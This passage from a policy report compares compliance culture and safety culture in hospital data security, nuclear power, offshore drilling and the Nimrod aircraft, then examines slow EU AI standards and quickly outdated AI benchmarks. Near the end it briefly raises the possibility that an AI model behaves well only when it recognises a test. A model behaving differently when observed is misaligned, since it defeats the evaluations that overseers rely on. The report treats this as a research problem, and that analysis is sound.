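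People who cite the study against regulation tend to leave out its estimate for legal pressure itself. The hazard ratio was 0.212, so hospitals under legal pressure had failures about 79% less often. That estimate is for a hospital with no security investment, and the advantage narrows as investment rises. Both findings may have the same cause. If a law makes every hospital take basic precautions, further spending has fewer failures left to prevent, so its measured effect shrinks even though patients' records are safer.

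The data do not show which explanation is right. Well-run hospitals may invest early and also avoid breaches for other reasons. The researchers corrected statistically for self-selection, but no correction removes every such difference. Hospitals with poor monitoring also discover fewer of their own breaches, so they look safer than they are. Johnson summarised the work in 2013 in Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, which dates the federal duty to disclose large breaches to about 2009. For most of the study period, the record of breaches therefore depended on weaker disclosure rules.

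In an earlier survey by the same researchers, *The Impact of Security Practices on Regulatory Compliance and Security Performance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2011), managers at 250 healthcare organisations rated their own compliance from one to seven in telephone interviews. The ratings had no significant connection with breaches. Managers gave higher ratings at organisations with policies for auditing themselves, while organisations with policies for preventing breaches had fewer breaches. Organisations with both kinds of policy did better than either kind alone would predict, so auditing still had some value. The results were preliminary, and managers' opinions are a rough measure of compliance.

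### Why certified organisations look safer

Supporters of cybersecurity certificates often argue that organisations holding them suffer less harm. For Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed certificate in basic defences, they cite insurance claims. This evidence is appealing because insurers pay out for actual losses, but the comparison has a selection problem, since organisations that seek certification may already differ from others in ways that affect their claims.

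Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, half of them careful and half careless. Each year 2% of the careful firms and 10% of the careless ones make a claim, and getting a certificate changes neither rate. Careful firms are more inclined to get certificates, so 400 of them have one, compared with 100 of the careless firms.

| | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 400 | 100 |
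| Careless | 100 | 400 |
| Claims from careful firms | 8 | 2 |
| Claims from careless firms | 10 | 40 |
| Claims per 100 firms | 3.6 | 8.4 |

The certified firms make 57% fewer claims even though the certificate has no effect. A real scheme may well prevent some attacks, in which case the insurer's figures would reflect both that effect and the difference between the firms.

Selection effects can also make an effective security measure look useless. Organisations with the most valuable data attract the most attacks and have the most reason to protect themselves, so those that use encryption may lose data more often than those that don't. Anyone who dismisses security rules because protected organisations still have breaches needs to account for this.

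Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing similar organisations before and after a change. In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) studied a federal programme under which hospitals attested that they had met standards for electronic health records, including the protection of patients' data. They matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, then compared how breaches changed in each group. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and later fell, and deliberate breaches by insiders were not linked to attestation.

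This is better evidence that certification can raise security. The gain arrived quickly and then stopped, as one would expect if hospitals fixed the items on a list and had no reason to go further. But matching cannot account for a hospital's attitude to security, which does not appear in the data.

Breach-notification laws, by contrast, require a company that loses customers' data to notify those customers, and mostly leave it to the company to decide how to prevent breaches. Because American states passed different versions in different years, researchers can compare a state that has just adopted a law with states that have not. Buckman, Hashim and colleagues (2019) used that variation in *Fool Me Twice?* and linked stricter sanctions to fewer breaches.

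Identity theft is the harm that matters most to customers, but it is a less direct test of such laws. A law could reduce it without making any company more secure, because people who receive a warning change their passwords and watch their bank accounts. That would help customers but provide little evidence of whether regulation improves the work of security staff. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, still described the effect of the laws on companies' security behaviour as "poorly understood".

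### Which requirements raised security

Security requirements help organisations more if they were doing little before. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), a study of 243 hospitals, found that compliance significantly improved actual security where a hospital's security operations were immature and had no effect where they were mature. A list of known precautions helps a hospital that had not taken them, while an experienced team mostly spends time proving what it already does. This difference may explain why the evidence on security standards is mixed.

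The largest AI developers resemble the mature hospitals in some ways, since they published safety frameworks before any law required them. A new company that crosses the legal threshold with a small safety team might gain more from regulation. But no company has mature methods for the unsolved problems, and there is no list of known precautions for a law to impose.

It also matters whether experts already agree on what works and can test for it. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi (2024) found that NIST's data encryption standards succeeded because the task was narrow, while its attempts to standardise the whole process of writing software had little influence. NIST has since turned to voluntary frameworks that tolerate a wide range of practices. Choi doubts that such a framework can establish whether a company took reasonable care, yet a 2018 Ohio law protects businesses from lawsuits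 over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to one.

Ohio's approach rewards a company for having a suitable programme, while a notification law makes it bear the consequences when the programme fails. The state AI laws combine the two by requiring companies to report incidents and penalising those that depart from their own frameworks.

Reporting duties can backfire when companies are penalized for what they report. The expert on the grid standards told Stevens and colleagues that power companies face fines even for faults they find and report themselves, so a company may be punished for looking harder for weaknesses. He proposed ending those fines and giving credit to companies that help the rest of the industry. The same changes would suit AI incident reporting, provided they did not excuse companies that had ignored a known danger.

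A standard improves only if its owners listen to people who find faults in it. The PCI council's working group replied to Stevens and colleagues and considered their other suggestions for version 4, but the IRS sent only automated replies when the researchers contacted it nine times in three months.

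## Compliance culture and safety culture in nuclear power, offshore drilling and military aviation

When a reactor core melts or an aircraft burns in flight, governments ask how engineers, managers and inspectors thought about safety, and their inquiries can go back 30 years. Officials rarely ask this about a company's staff when it loses customers' card data, where the harm is mostly financial. Several of the inquiries into reactor and aircraft accidents found that people had met the rules, or filed the required documents, and had stopped looking for danger.

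### What safety culture adds to compliance

INSAG, an advisory group of nuclear experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. People soon used the term without agreeing on its meaning, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that makes it an overriding priority for nuclear safety issues to "receive the attention warranted by their significance". In everyday terms, it means shared habits that put safety first, including where no rule applies.

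In a compliance culture, people ask only whether they have met the requirements. In a safety culture, INSAG expects staff to follow procedures strictly, even when a quicker method exists, but it considers good practices "not sufficient if applied mechanically". It also expects staff to question what they are doing, for instance by asking what could go wrong and whether anything about the task is unusual.

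Suppose a plant's licence allows its reactor to lose up to one gallon of cooling water a minute from leaks that nobody has traced. The leakage was 0.1 gallons a minute in January and is 0.3 in March. In a compliance culture, the manager sees that the figure is well below the limit, logs it and keeps the plant running. In a safety culture, the manager worries that the leak has tripled in two months, so she sends people to find it and shuts the reactor down if they can't reach the pipes otherwise. No rule requires this, and every idle day costs money. The cause may turn out to be only a worn seal, so she needs superiors who will support her decision even then. For this reason, INSAG asked companies not to base rewards on output alone.

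Attitudes cannot be seen directly, so INSAG looked for signs of them, such as the number of repairs waiting and how thoroughly managers review mistakes. A plant that wanted a good mark could improve these signs without changing its attitudes. The group expected every organisation to answer "But this is what we do already", and it offered its questions as an aid to self-examination rather than a yes-or-no checklist. It also asked regulators not to insist on methods simply because the industry had used them in the past. The IAEA (1998) later described three stages in the growth of a safety culture, the first of which rests solely on rules and regulations. On that view, the danger is that an organisation does not move beyond the first stage.

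### Three Mile Island and the preoccupation with regulations

In 1979, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, reported "a preoccupation with regulations". It accepted that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to issue rules, but found that they had become so long and complex that the plant's owner, its suppliers and the NRC itself spent immense effort on ensuring compliance, and people came to treat compliance as the same thing as safety. The Kemeny Commission concluded that regulations could then become "a negative factor in nuclear safety".

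Its account of how this happened begins with engineers and regulators reasonably asking what the worst possible equipment failure was. They settled on the break of a huge pipe carrying cooling water, studied that accident for years and designed plants to survive it. Because a large break happens so fast that machines have to respond automatically, the operators' judgement seemed to matter little. Smaller faults develop slowly and happen more often, and controlling them depends on people making the right decisions. Three Mile Island was an accident of this kind, in which several modest failures confused the staff who had to manage them.

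The rules also classed only some equipment as "safety-related". According to the President's Commission, the plant's quality checks skipped equipment not classed this way, including the relief valve that stuck open during the accident. The operators' training met the NRC's standards, but Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety* reported that the commission found those standards "shallow".

The NRC's handling of open questions comes closest to the worry about AI. If the NRC labelled a problem "generic", meaning that it affected many plants, an individual plant didn't have to solve it before getting a licence. The NRC kept licensing plants without a deadline for solving these problems. The President's Commission thought the practice would have been acceptable if the NRC had had a strict procedure for solving them on time, but without one, the label could become a convenient way to postpone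 a difficult decision.

The Three Mile Island accident is still poor evidence that too much regulation makes plants dangerous, because the plant's owner had not followed all the rules. The NRC proposed fining it $155,000, the legal maximum, for safety violations, and a shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. *Three Mile Island*, a report in which the audit office of the US Congress (GAO) reviewed eight investigations, found that most investigators blamed a combination of faulty equipment, poor training, poor design and inadequate procedures. The NRC had known about many of these weaknesses for some time and had considered most of them unimportant.

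The President's Commission asked for strict government standards, not fewer rules, and wanted the industry to set and police its own "standards of excellence."

### Peer pressure among nuclear companies

After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit body that Oil & Gas Journal later suggested as a model for offshore drilling. INPO regularly inspects and assesses each nuclear plant, but it has no federal authority and does not publish its criticism. Claims Journal (2010) describes a harsh but private review by people from other plants, followed by pressure on chief executives. The executives meet several times a year, must attend the meeting that discusses the plant evaluations, and have to answer for plants that perform poorly. The chairman of one power company said he always knew what was going on at his two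 nuclear units and knew less about his coal-fired ones.

INPO also has some harder sanctions. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, it persuaded some companies in its first 15 years to shut plants down or delay starting them until they had fixed particular safety problems. A plant's rating affects its premiums with the industry's collective insurer. World Nuclear News is an industry outlet and its account comes largely from INPO, but the pressure it describes makes sense because one company's accident can hurt all the others. After Three Mile Island, the American industry did not expand for more than three decades.

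Peer review can miss serious problems too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while both the NRC and INPO were inspecting the plant. Nobody had followed up the signs as the second manager in the invented example did. Industry oversight evidently does not guarantee that habit of mind any more than government oversight does.

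AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's reasons to police one another, since a disaster at one could expose all of them to public anger or strict laws. But they also compete directly for customers and researchers, so a company that showed its rivals its worst safety failures would give away more than a nuclear operator does.

### Plants that copied a rule and plants that adapted it

*Implementing Externally Induced Innovations* (Marcus, 1988) compares how ordinary nuclear plants, rather than plants that had accidents, responded to a rule introduced after Three Mile Island. Investigators had concluded that staff at Three Mile Island could have learned from similar events elsewhere. In 1980 the NRC therefore required each newly licensed plant to have an independent safety group of five full-time engineers to study incidents at their own and other plants and suggest ways to prevent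 them. The engineers worked at the plant but reported to someone outside the chain of command for producing power. The group could cost a plant more than half a million dollars a year.

Marcus and his team compared plants' technical documents with the NRC's standard text, and they conducted 80 interviews at 13 plants between February and September 1982. They classed five plants as rule-bound because these had copied the NRC's text or done little more than the NRC expected. They classed eight as autonomous. Some had adapted the requirement to their own organisation, for example by creating a safety department whose head reported to a top executive. Others were older plants that had set up or planned a safety group although the rule did not apply to them.

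Four plants had almost identical engineering groups on paper, though two had set them up only when required and two had acted earlier. An inspector who checked for five engineers with the right reporting line would have passed all four. At the plants that had waited, the engineers worked in a temporary building in the car park and needed visitors' badges to enter the plant. One plant manager pointed to a huge stack of their recommendations and held his thumb and forefinger a quarter of an inch apart to show how many he had acted on. At the other two plants, staff described the engineers as experienced people with a sense of what was possible, and managers carried out their suggestions promptly.

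The plants' average results also differed:

| | Rule-bound plants (5) | Autonomous plants (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe events reported, 1981 | 92.6 | 49.4 |
| Unsafe events reported, 1982 | 109.2 | 45.3 |
| Events due to human error, 1982 | 34.0 | 11.1 |
| Share of possible power generated, 1982 | 59.1% | 61.7% |
| Years in commercial operation | 4.4 | 8.5 |

The rule-bound plants had three times as many human-error events as the autonomous plants, which did not achieve their better record by producing less power. The gap stayed between 20 and 25 events when Marcus controlled for various combinations of earlier events, age, profits, size and debt. A plant's record in 1981 predicted its approach for 85% of the plants. He concluded that a bad record leaves managers little room to do anything but follow rules to the letter, which keeps the record bad.

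A simpler explanation is that well-run plants make fewer errors and also have the confidence to adapt a rule. Marcus had no comparable count of human errors for 1981, so he could not check whether adapting the rule had reduced them. Total events rose by 18% at the rule-bound plants and fell by 8% at the others, which gives him some support, but this is a change over one year at 13 plants. The plants also reported their own events, and some reported more readily than others. This evidence is too weak to support Marcus's conclusion that the worst plants would probably improve if the NRC gave them more freedom.

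The study is better evidence that a regulator cannot require the useful part of some measures. The hospitals that Kwon and Johnson studied gained from security rules when their own security was immature, whereas the weakest nuclear plants seemed to gain least from the NRC's rule. Both findings can be true if the kind of rule matters. A listed precaution protects a weak hospital whatever its managers think of it, but a plant gains nothing from its five engineers if its manager ignores them. Many duties in the new AI laws, such as assessing risks and making senior staff responsible for them, also depend more on managers than a listed precaution does.

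Marcus also described a problem that AI companies will recognize. Plants took a long time to fill the five posts because the industry was short of skilled people, and the NRC's plan after the accident had more than 100 other items.

### Piper Alpha and the move to safety cases

In 1988, a ruptured gas line set off explosions on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 165 of its crew and two rescuers. Britain responded by moving from prescriptive rules towards requiring each offshore operator to write a safety case. Under prescriptive rules, officials specify the equipment and procedures, and inspectors check that they are in place. Haddon-Cave's speech for the disaster's 25th anniversary, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), gives the usual definition of a safety case: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system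 is safe for a given use in a given environment.

In a simplified, invented example, an operator claims that its crew would survive a gas leak near the compressor. It supports this with three smaller claims: detectors will raise the alarm within ten seconds, valves will then cut off the gas within a minute, and everyone can reach a shelter that withstands fire for two hours. Each claim needs evidence, such as test records for the valves or timings from drills. A critic can challenge any part of this argument, for instance by asking whether the leak could also cut the power to the valves.

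This approach helps with the problems that worry people about AI rules. The operator has to look for dangers that no official has thought of, and it can adopt a better detector without waiting for officials to rewrite a regulation, so methods are less likely to stagnate. But the safety argument depends on the operator's list of dangers. If nobody thought of a leak in the kitchen, the crew remains at risk even if the argument about the compressor is sound.

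*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the report by the US National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, offers some evidence that the newer approach worked. From 2004 to 2009, the rate of deaths per hour worked offshore was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission attributed the gap to differences in culture and regulation. The comparison is rough because the regions differ in much besides their rules. Neither had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in those years, so the figures mostly reflect ordinary accidents and provide little evidence about the rare explosions that safety cases exist to prevent.

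In November 2003, a gas line ruptured on BP's Forties Alpha platform in British waters and flooded it with methane. Nobody died, because the day was windy and nothing set off a spark. BP admitted that it had broken the law by letting pipes corrode and paid a fine of $290,000. An engineer who was on the platform told the commission that BP concentrated on its workers' personal safety and neglected the upkeep of its facilities.

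### Injury rates as a proxy at BP

The engineer's complaint depends on the distinction between occupational safety and process safety. Occupational safety means preventing slips, sprains and other accidents to individual workers. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials contained through sound design, maintenance and checks on every change to the equipment. A company can count sprained ankles every month, but most refineries go for years without a major explosion, so it is tempting to use the injury rate as a measure of safety in general.

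On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board found that managers had "paid attention to, measured, and rewarded" personal safety rather than process safety. BP had cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and aimed to cut them by another 25% in 2005, though much of the refinery was in disrepair. The equipment that caused the blast was a 1950s design that many companies had long since abandoned. BP had considered removing it in 2002 but kept it, partly because of cost and partly because an exemption in the air pollution rules allowed it to stay.

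Injury counts can be a misleading proxy for the risk of a major accident. In a hypothetical refinery, yearly injuries fall from 40 to 10 over ten years, while worn equipment raises the yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50. The company's published safety figure improves every year, but expected deaths from explosions quadruple, from 0.075 to 0.3 a year. Ten years without an explosion would reveal little, because the chance of that is about 82% at a yearly risk of 1 in 50, compared with 95% at 1 in 200.

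Four years after Texas City, BP's sustainability review reported that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. The figure was real, but as in the multitask model, managers had put effort into the kind of safety that they measured and rewarded. AI companies face the same temptation because they can count refused requests and reported incidents every week, while the catastrophes that the state laws mention may never have happened.

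### Deepwater Horizon and the gaps in American rules

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 men. BP's recent drilling record in the Gulf had reportedly been excellent. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, staff at BP, the rig's owner Transocean and the cementing contractor Halliburton made a series of decisions that saved time and money without fully understanding the risks. The cement had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests before the company's crew pumped it into the well.

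Transocean had commissioned a safety survey of the rig weeks earlier. The reviewers rated the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management. But 46% of the crew surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Such fear would weaken any system that depends on people raising concerns.

Compliance work is unlikely to have distracted anyone from the cement, because the federal government had no meaningful rules on cementing a well, testing the cement, or conducting the negative-pressure test, a basic check that oil and gas cannot enter the well. Government rules on drilling drew heavily on standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which was also the industry's main lobbyist. One industry representative told the commission that these standards had increasingly become a "lowest common denominator" that almost every operator could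 already meet.

The institute had also spent years opposing a rule to require every operator to have a complete system for managing safety and environmental risk. The Interior Department announced that rule in September 2010, five months after the blowout and almost two decades after Britain adopted a similar approach. The commission wanted the government to go further and create an independent safety authority.

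A contractor's attitude can be a form of compliance culture even where the law sets no requirement. Halliburton had also cemented the Montara well off Australia. The cement seal failed, and in August 2009 the well blew out and leaked for two and a half months. The Australian inquiry declined to criticise the company because the well's operator had not expected it to "value add" by doing more than follow instructions.

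The same chapter reports that Tad Patzek, who chaired the petroleum engineering department at the University of Texas, told Congress in 2010 that the oil and gas industry had eliminated most of its research capabilities over three decades. He described academic research as "permanently starved of funding" and blamed these losses for a shortage of people able to make quick, correct decisions offshore. Patzek had an interest in more money for departments like his, but the head of the federal offshore regulator reported that the chairs of other petroleum engineering departments were also greatly concerned about how little research companies did on drilling safety.

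Light regulation evidently did not preserve safety research in this industry, since companies cut the research even though they had few duties that could have taken up their researchers' time. Someone who opposes an AI rule because it might displace research needs a reason to think companies would fund that research without the rule.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had met a pipe carrying air at around 400 degrees. The aircraft had a safety case, which the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined during a two-year investigation for the government. In his review, which Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes, he called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a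 competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

The Ministry of Defence outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. The work took four years and cost £400,000. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, told nuclear engineers that none of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrods took part, and few knew that the document existed. Officials accepted it as complete at a slide presentation, although 40% of the listed risks, including the fatal one, remained unresolved or poorly controlled. The document did not deal with the lack of fire suppression in the part of the fuselage where the fire started. A hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the work was under way, but this did not change the result.

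Many of those involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was "safe anyway", so they treated the job as paperwork. The review found the same faults in many of the ministry's other safety cases and listed twelve:

| Fault | How it appeared |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic length | Writers padded documents with repetition, often to justify the bill |
| Obscure language | Few readers could follow the text |
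| Wood for the trees | Minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones |
| Archaeology | Writers dug up design paperwork from decades before |
| Routine outsourcing | Consultants wrote about aircraft they might never have seen |
| Missing operators | Crews and mechanics had little or no say |
| Disproportion | The cost bore no relation to the risks |
| Ignoring age | Writers described the aircraft as designed, not as worn |
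| Compliance only | Writers followed a set format and gave the customer the answer it wanted |
| Audits of process | Auditors checked how people had produced the document, not whether it was right |
| Self-fulfilling argument | Writers set out to argue that the aircraft was safe, not to find out why it might not be |
| Not a living document | Nobody used the document once it was finished |

Haddon-Cave pointed out that Lord Cullen had made several of these criticisms in 2001, in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, so the faults seem to come from the method rather than from one ministry. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described another fault, the "apologetic safety case", whose writers admit that something doesn't quite work as intended but argue that this is acceptable because a redesign would cost too much. Karnofsky described pressure at Anthropic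 to conclude that models lacked a dangerous ability because the alternative was a long pause, and that pressure could produce the same kind of argument.

He called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and proposed keeping the method but changing who does the work and what they set out to prove. He wanted the ministry to rename them "Risk Cases", so that writers would start from the dangers instead of assuming safety. The military would write them itself, with a major role for front-line crews and mechanics. They should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite", which he shortened to SHAPED. The government accepted almost all of his recommendations and set up a new Military Aviation Authority in 2010. This is evidence of his influence, but it doesn't show whether people find more hazards with the new documents. The six principles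 also do little about two of the faults he listed, working only for compliance and auditing only the process, because someone writing a short, clear, home-grown document can still give the answer their boss wants.

For AI companies, the remedy conflicts with the easiest way to protect research time. A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice already writes something like a safety case, since it draws up its own scenarios of harm and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It could give the writing to consultants or a compliance office and leave its researchers alone, roughly as the ministry did. Or it could ask the people who know the model best to write it, and lose some of their research time. In the earlier formula, the second choice lowers *h*, the share of the work that extra people do, but probably raises *s*, the share that is itself research, because those people may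 discover something while writing. A consultant who had never worked on Anthropic's filters might have missed the weak points that Karnofsky noticed while preparing the company's report.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

Governments commission inquiries after accidents, so the inquiries don't count the times when compliance paperwork led someone to fix a dangerous part. Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. Every American nuclear plant in 1979 worked under the same regulations, and only Three Mile Island had a meltdown, so a preoccupation with the rules cannot by itself explain the accident.

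These industries do not show that one kind of rule is generally safer. The United States relied on specific rules for offshore drilling, but they did not address the cement at Macondo. Britain relied on a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, and its writers failed to deal with the risk of fuel reaching a hot pipe.

Rules and paperwork have also worked well. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost a submarine outside combat about every three years. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy set up SUBSAFE in 54 days. The programme's written requirements, inspections and certificates cover a submarine from design to retirement. By the time of *Changing Business as Usual*, the Navy had lost no submarine with a SUBSAFE certificate. The officers who run the programme describe their attitude as "chronic uneasiness". Managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose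 only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved. SUBSAFE also has the narrow task of keeping water out and letting the crew recover if it gets in. As with the encryption standards that Choi studied, people could write good rules because they knew what the rules had to achieve.

AI developers know much less about their hazards than engineers in these industries do. Any engineer who had looked at the Nimrod's fuel lines and hot pipes together would have understood the danger, and the methods for removing it were decades old. An AI company may investigate whether its model behaves well only when it recognises a test and still not find out. Safety cases for AI training, which some researchers propose (discussed in "Rules designed to reward progress on unsolved AI safety problems"), would therefore need evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce. A writer who cares only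 about approval would use a benchmark score instead, while one who cares about the danger would state that the evidence is missing, which gives the company a reason to fund the research needed to produce it.

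## Fixing early AI tests in technical standards

A company that follows an official technical standard has less reason to replace a weak test with a better one than a company that writes its own safety argument, because the standard gives it legal protection for running the old test. Critics of regulation therefore fear ossification, in which tests from the early years of AI stay in official use after researchers have stopped trusting them. The European Union is the best place to check whether this happens, because it has tied its AI rules to technical standards more closely than any American state has.

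### How a European standard gains legal force

EU product laws state the result a product must achieve, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", and since 1985 have left most of the engineering detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes the steps, and the Commission gave a longer account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

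1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of three recognised bodies and lists the legal requirements that the standards should cover. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
2. A committee writes the drafts. CEN and CENELEC set up theirs, called JTC 21, in June 2021, and experts join it through their national bodies. Commission officials attend its meetings and review drafts but have no vote.
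3. The national bodies invite comments on a public draft and later vote on the final text.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

A standard has no legal effect until the last step. After that, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means officials must treat the company as meeting the matching legal requirement unless they can prove otherwise. The presumption covers only that requirement. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants might follow a cited standard on record-keeping and still have to show separately that its rankings are accurate.

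Companies may comply without following harmonised standards, so the law allows better methods. But suppose a cited standard names Test A, and researchers then develop Test B, which catches failures that A misses. A company that runs only A is still presumed to comply, while one that runs only B may be safer but has to defend its choice "line by line" (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). Running both tests costs more than running A alone and brings no extra legal protection, so most companies would probably run only A.

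A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard after its citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw it. Somebody has to notice the problem and make the case, however. (Rules that schedule their own revision belong to "Rules designed to reward progress on unsolved AI safety problems".)

### More than three years to the first AI standard

The Commission requested AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act became law, and replaced the request in 2025 with one that matched the final text. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. All ten concern "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those used in fields such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. None of the standards in preparation covers the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

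In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The standards had been due by August 2025, according to the newsletter adamleonsmith, but slipped into 2026, close to the law's deadline. The high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026 to uses such as hiring, and a year later to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

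The EU postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). A draft from the Council of the European Union (2026) listed "the delayed preparation of standards" among the reasons. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products, a delay of 12 months, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, explains in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that companies were meant to have the standards before the requirements took effect.

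The first standard to pass was EN 18286, on quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet the rules. CEN sent out a public draft in October 2025 and closed the final vote in June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July and its citation to 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standard "changes everything". *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, describes a narrower effect, in which companies that follow the standard get a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management, one of the ten areas.

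Because the process has been slow, people whom AI systems judge for jobs will wait 16 months longer for the law's protection, a harm that has little to do with outdated tests. The delay may also have prevented some harm, since a committee that had hurried to finish in 2024 might have written that year's tests into its text.

The Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards fail. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but could issue guidance to fill the gap.

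### Tests that expire before a standard takes effect

Three well-known AI tests became much less informative in less time than EN 18286 needed.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software faults for models to repair. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software developers checked the problems. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct repairs.

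FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them at launch in July 2025. In September 2026 a model scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI had corrected the problems between the two scores, so they are not strictly comparable, but corrections alone could hardly account for a rise of more than 90 points.

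METR estimates how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It published results from a revised set of tasks in January 2026. By May, one model had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure longer times with its current tasks.

| | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, request to citation | May 2023 | October 2026 | 41 |
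| EN 18286, public draft to citation | October 2025 | October 2026 | 12 |
| SWE-bench Verified, release to withdrawal | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, launch to saturation | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 |
| METR's revised tasks, first results to ceiling | January 2026 | May 2026 | Just over 3 |

Suppose the committee had put FrontierMath Tier 4 into its October 2025 draft, when the test was three months old, and had let companies treat any model that scored under 20% as weak at advanced mathematics. On EN 18286's timetable, the Commission would have cited the standard in October 2026, a month after the test stopped distinguishing between the best models. If the committee had named SWE-bench Verified instead, the standard would have given legal standing to a test that marked correct answers wrong.

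The comparison has limits because all three tests measure what the most capable models can do, and most high-risk systems are nowhere near that frontier. A test for software that detects cracks in railway tracks does not become outdated as the software improves, since the cracks stay much the same. A saturated test also remains useful for smaller models. But a test for a dangerous ability, such as helping with a weapon, can reassure people only while models fail it. Once they all pass, the test no longer separates slightly dangerous models from very dangerous ones, and the company needs a harder test at about the time when the result matters most.

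### What can freeze, and how fast

A named benchmark is only one of the things that a rule can fix in place.

| What the rule fixes | Example | Why it ages |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark | SWE-bench Verified | Models learn the questions or reach the top score, or people find errors |
| A number | 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training computation | Developers get the same ability from less computation |
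| A procedure | Recording every change to a system | New ways of building and using models leave gaps |
| A vocabulary | "Risk" as probability combined with severity | New dangers fit the words badly |

Benchmarks become outdated fastest because developers train their models to do better on them or on similar tasks. Numerical thresholds aren't under the same direct pressure, but what they indicate changes as technology improves. Procedures and vocabulary are general enough to stay in use through several generations of models, but they also cause harm, more slowly, by shaping what people think to look for.

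The best example of a numerical threshold is in the AI Act, which places heavier duties on general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk" and presumes that a model does if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. The American state laws use 10<sup>26</sup>. Lawmakers chose computation as a proxy for dangerous abilities because a developer knows it before the model exists and an official can check it from records.

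Training computation is a fairly good proxy for ability among models of about the same date. In the MASK honesty study, for instance, models trained with more computation were usually more accurate. But this correlation does not mean that the same amount of computation will produce the same ability two years later.

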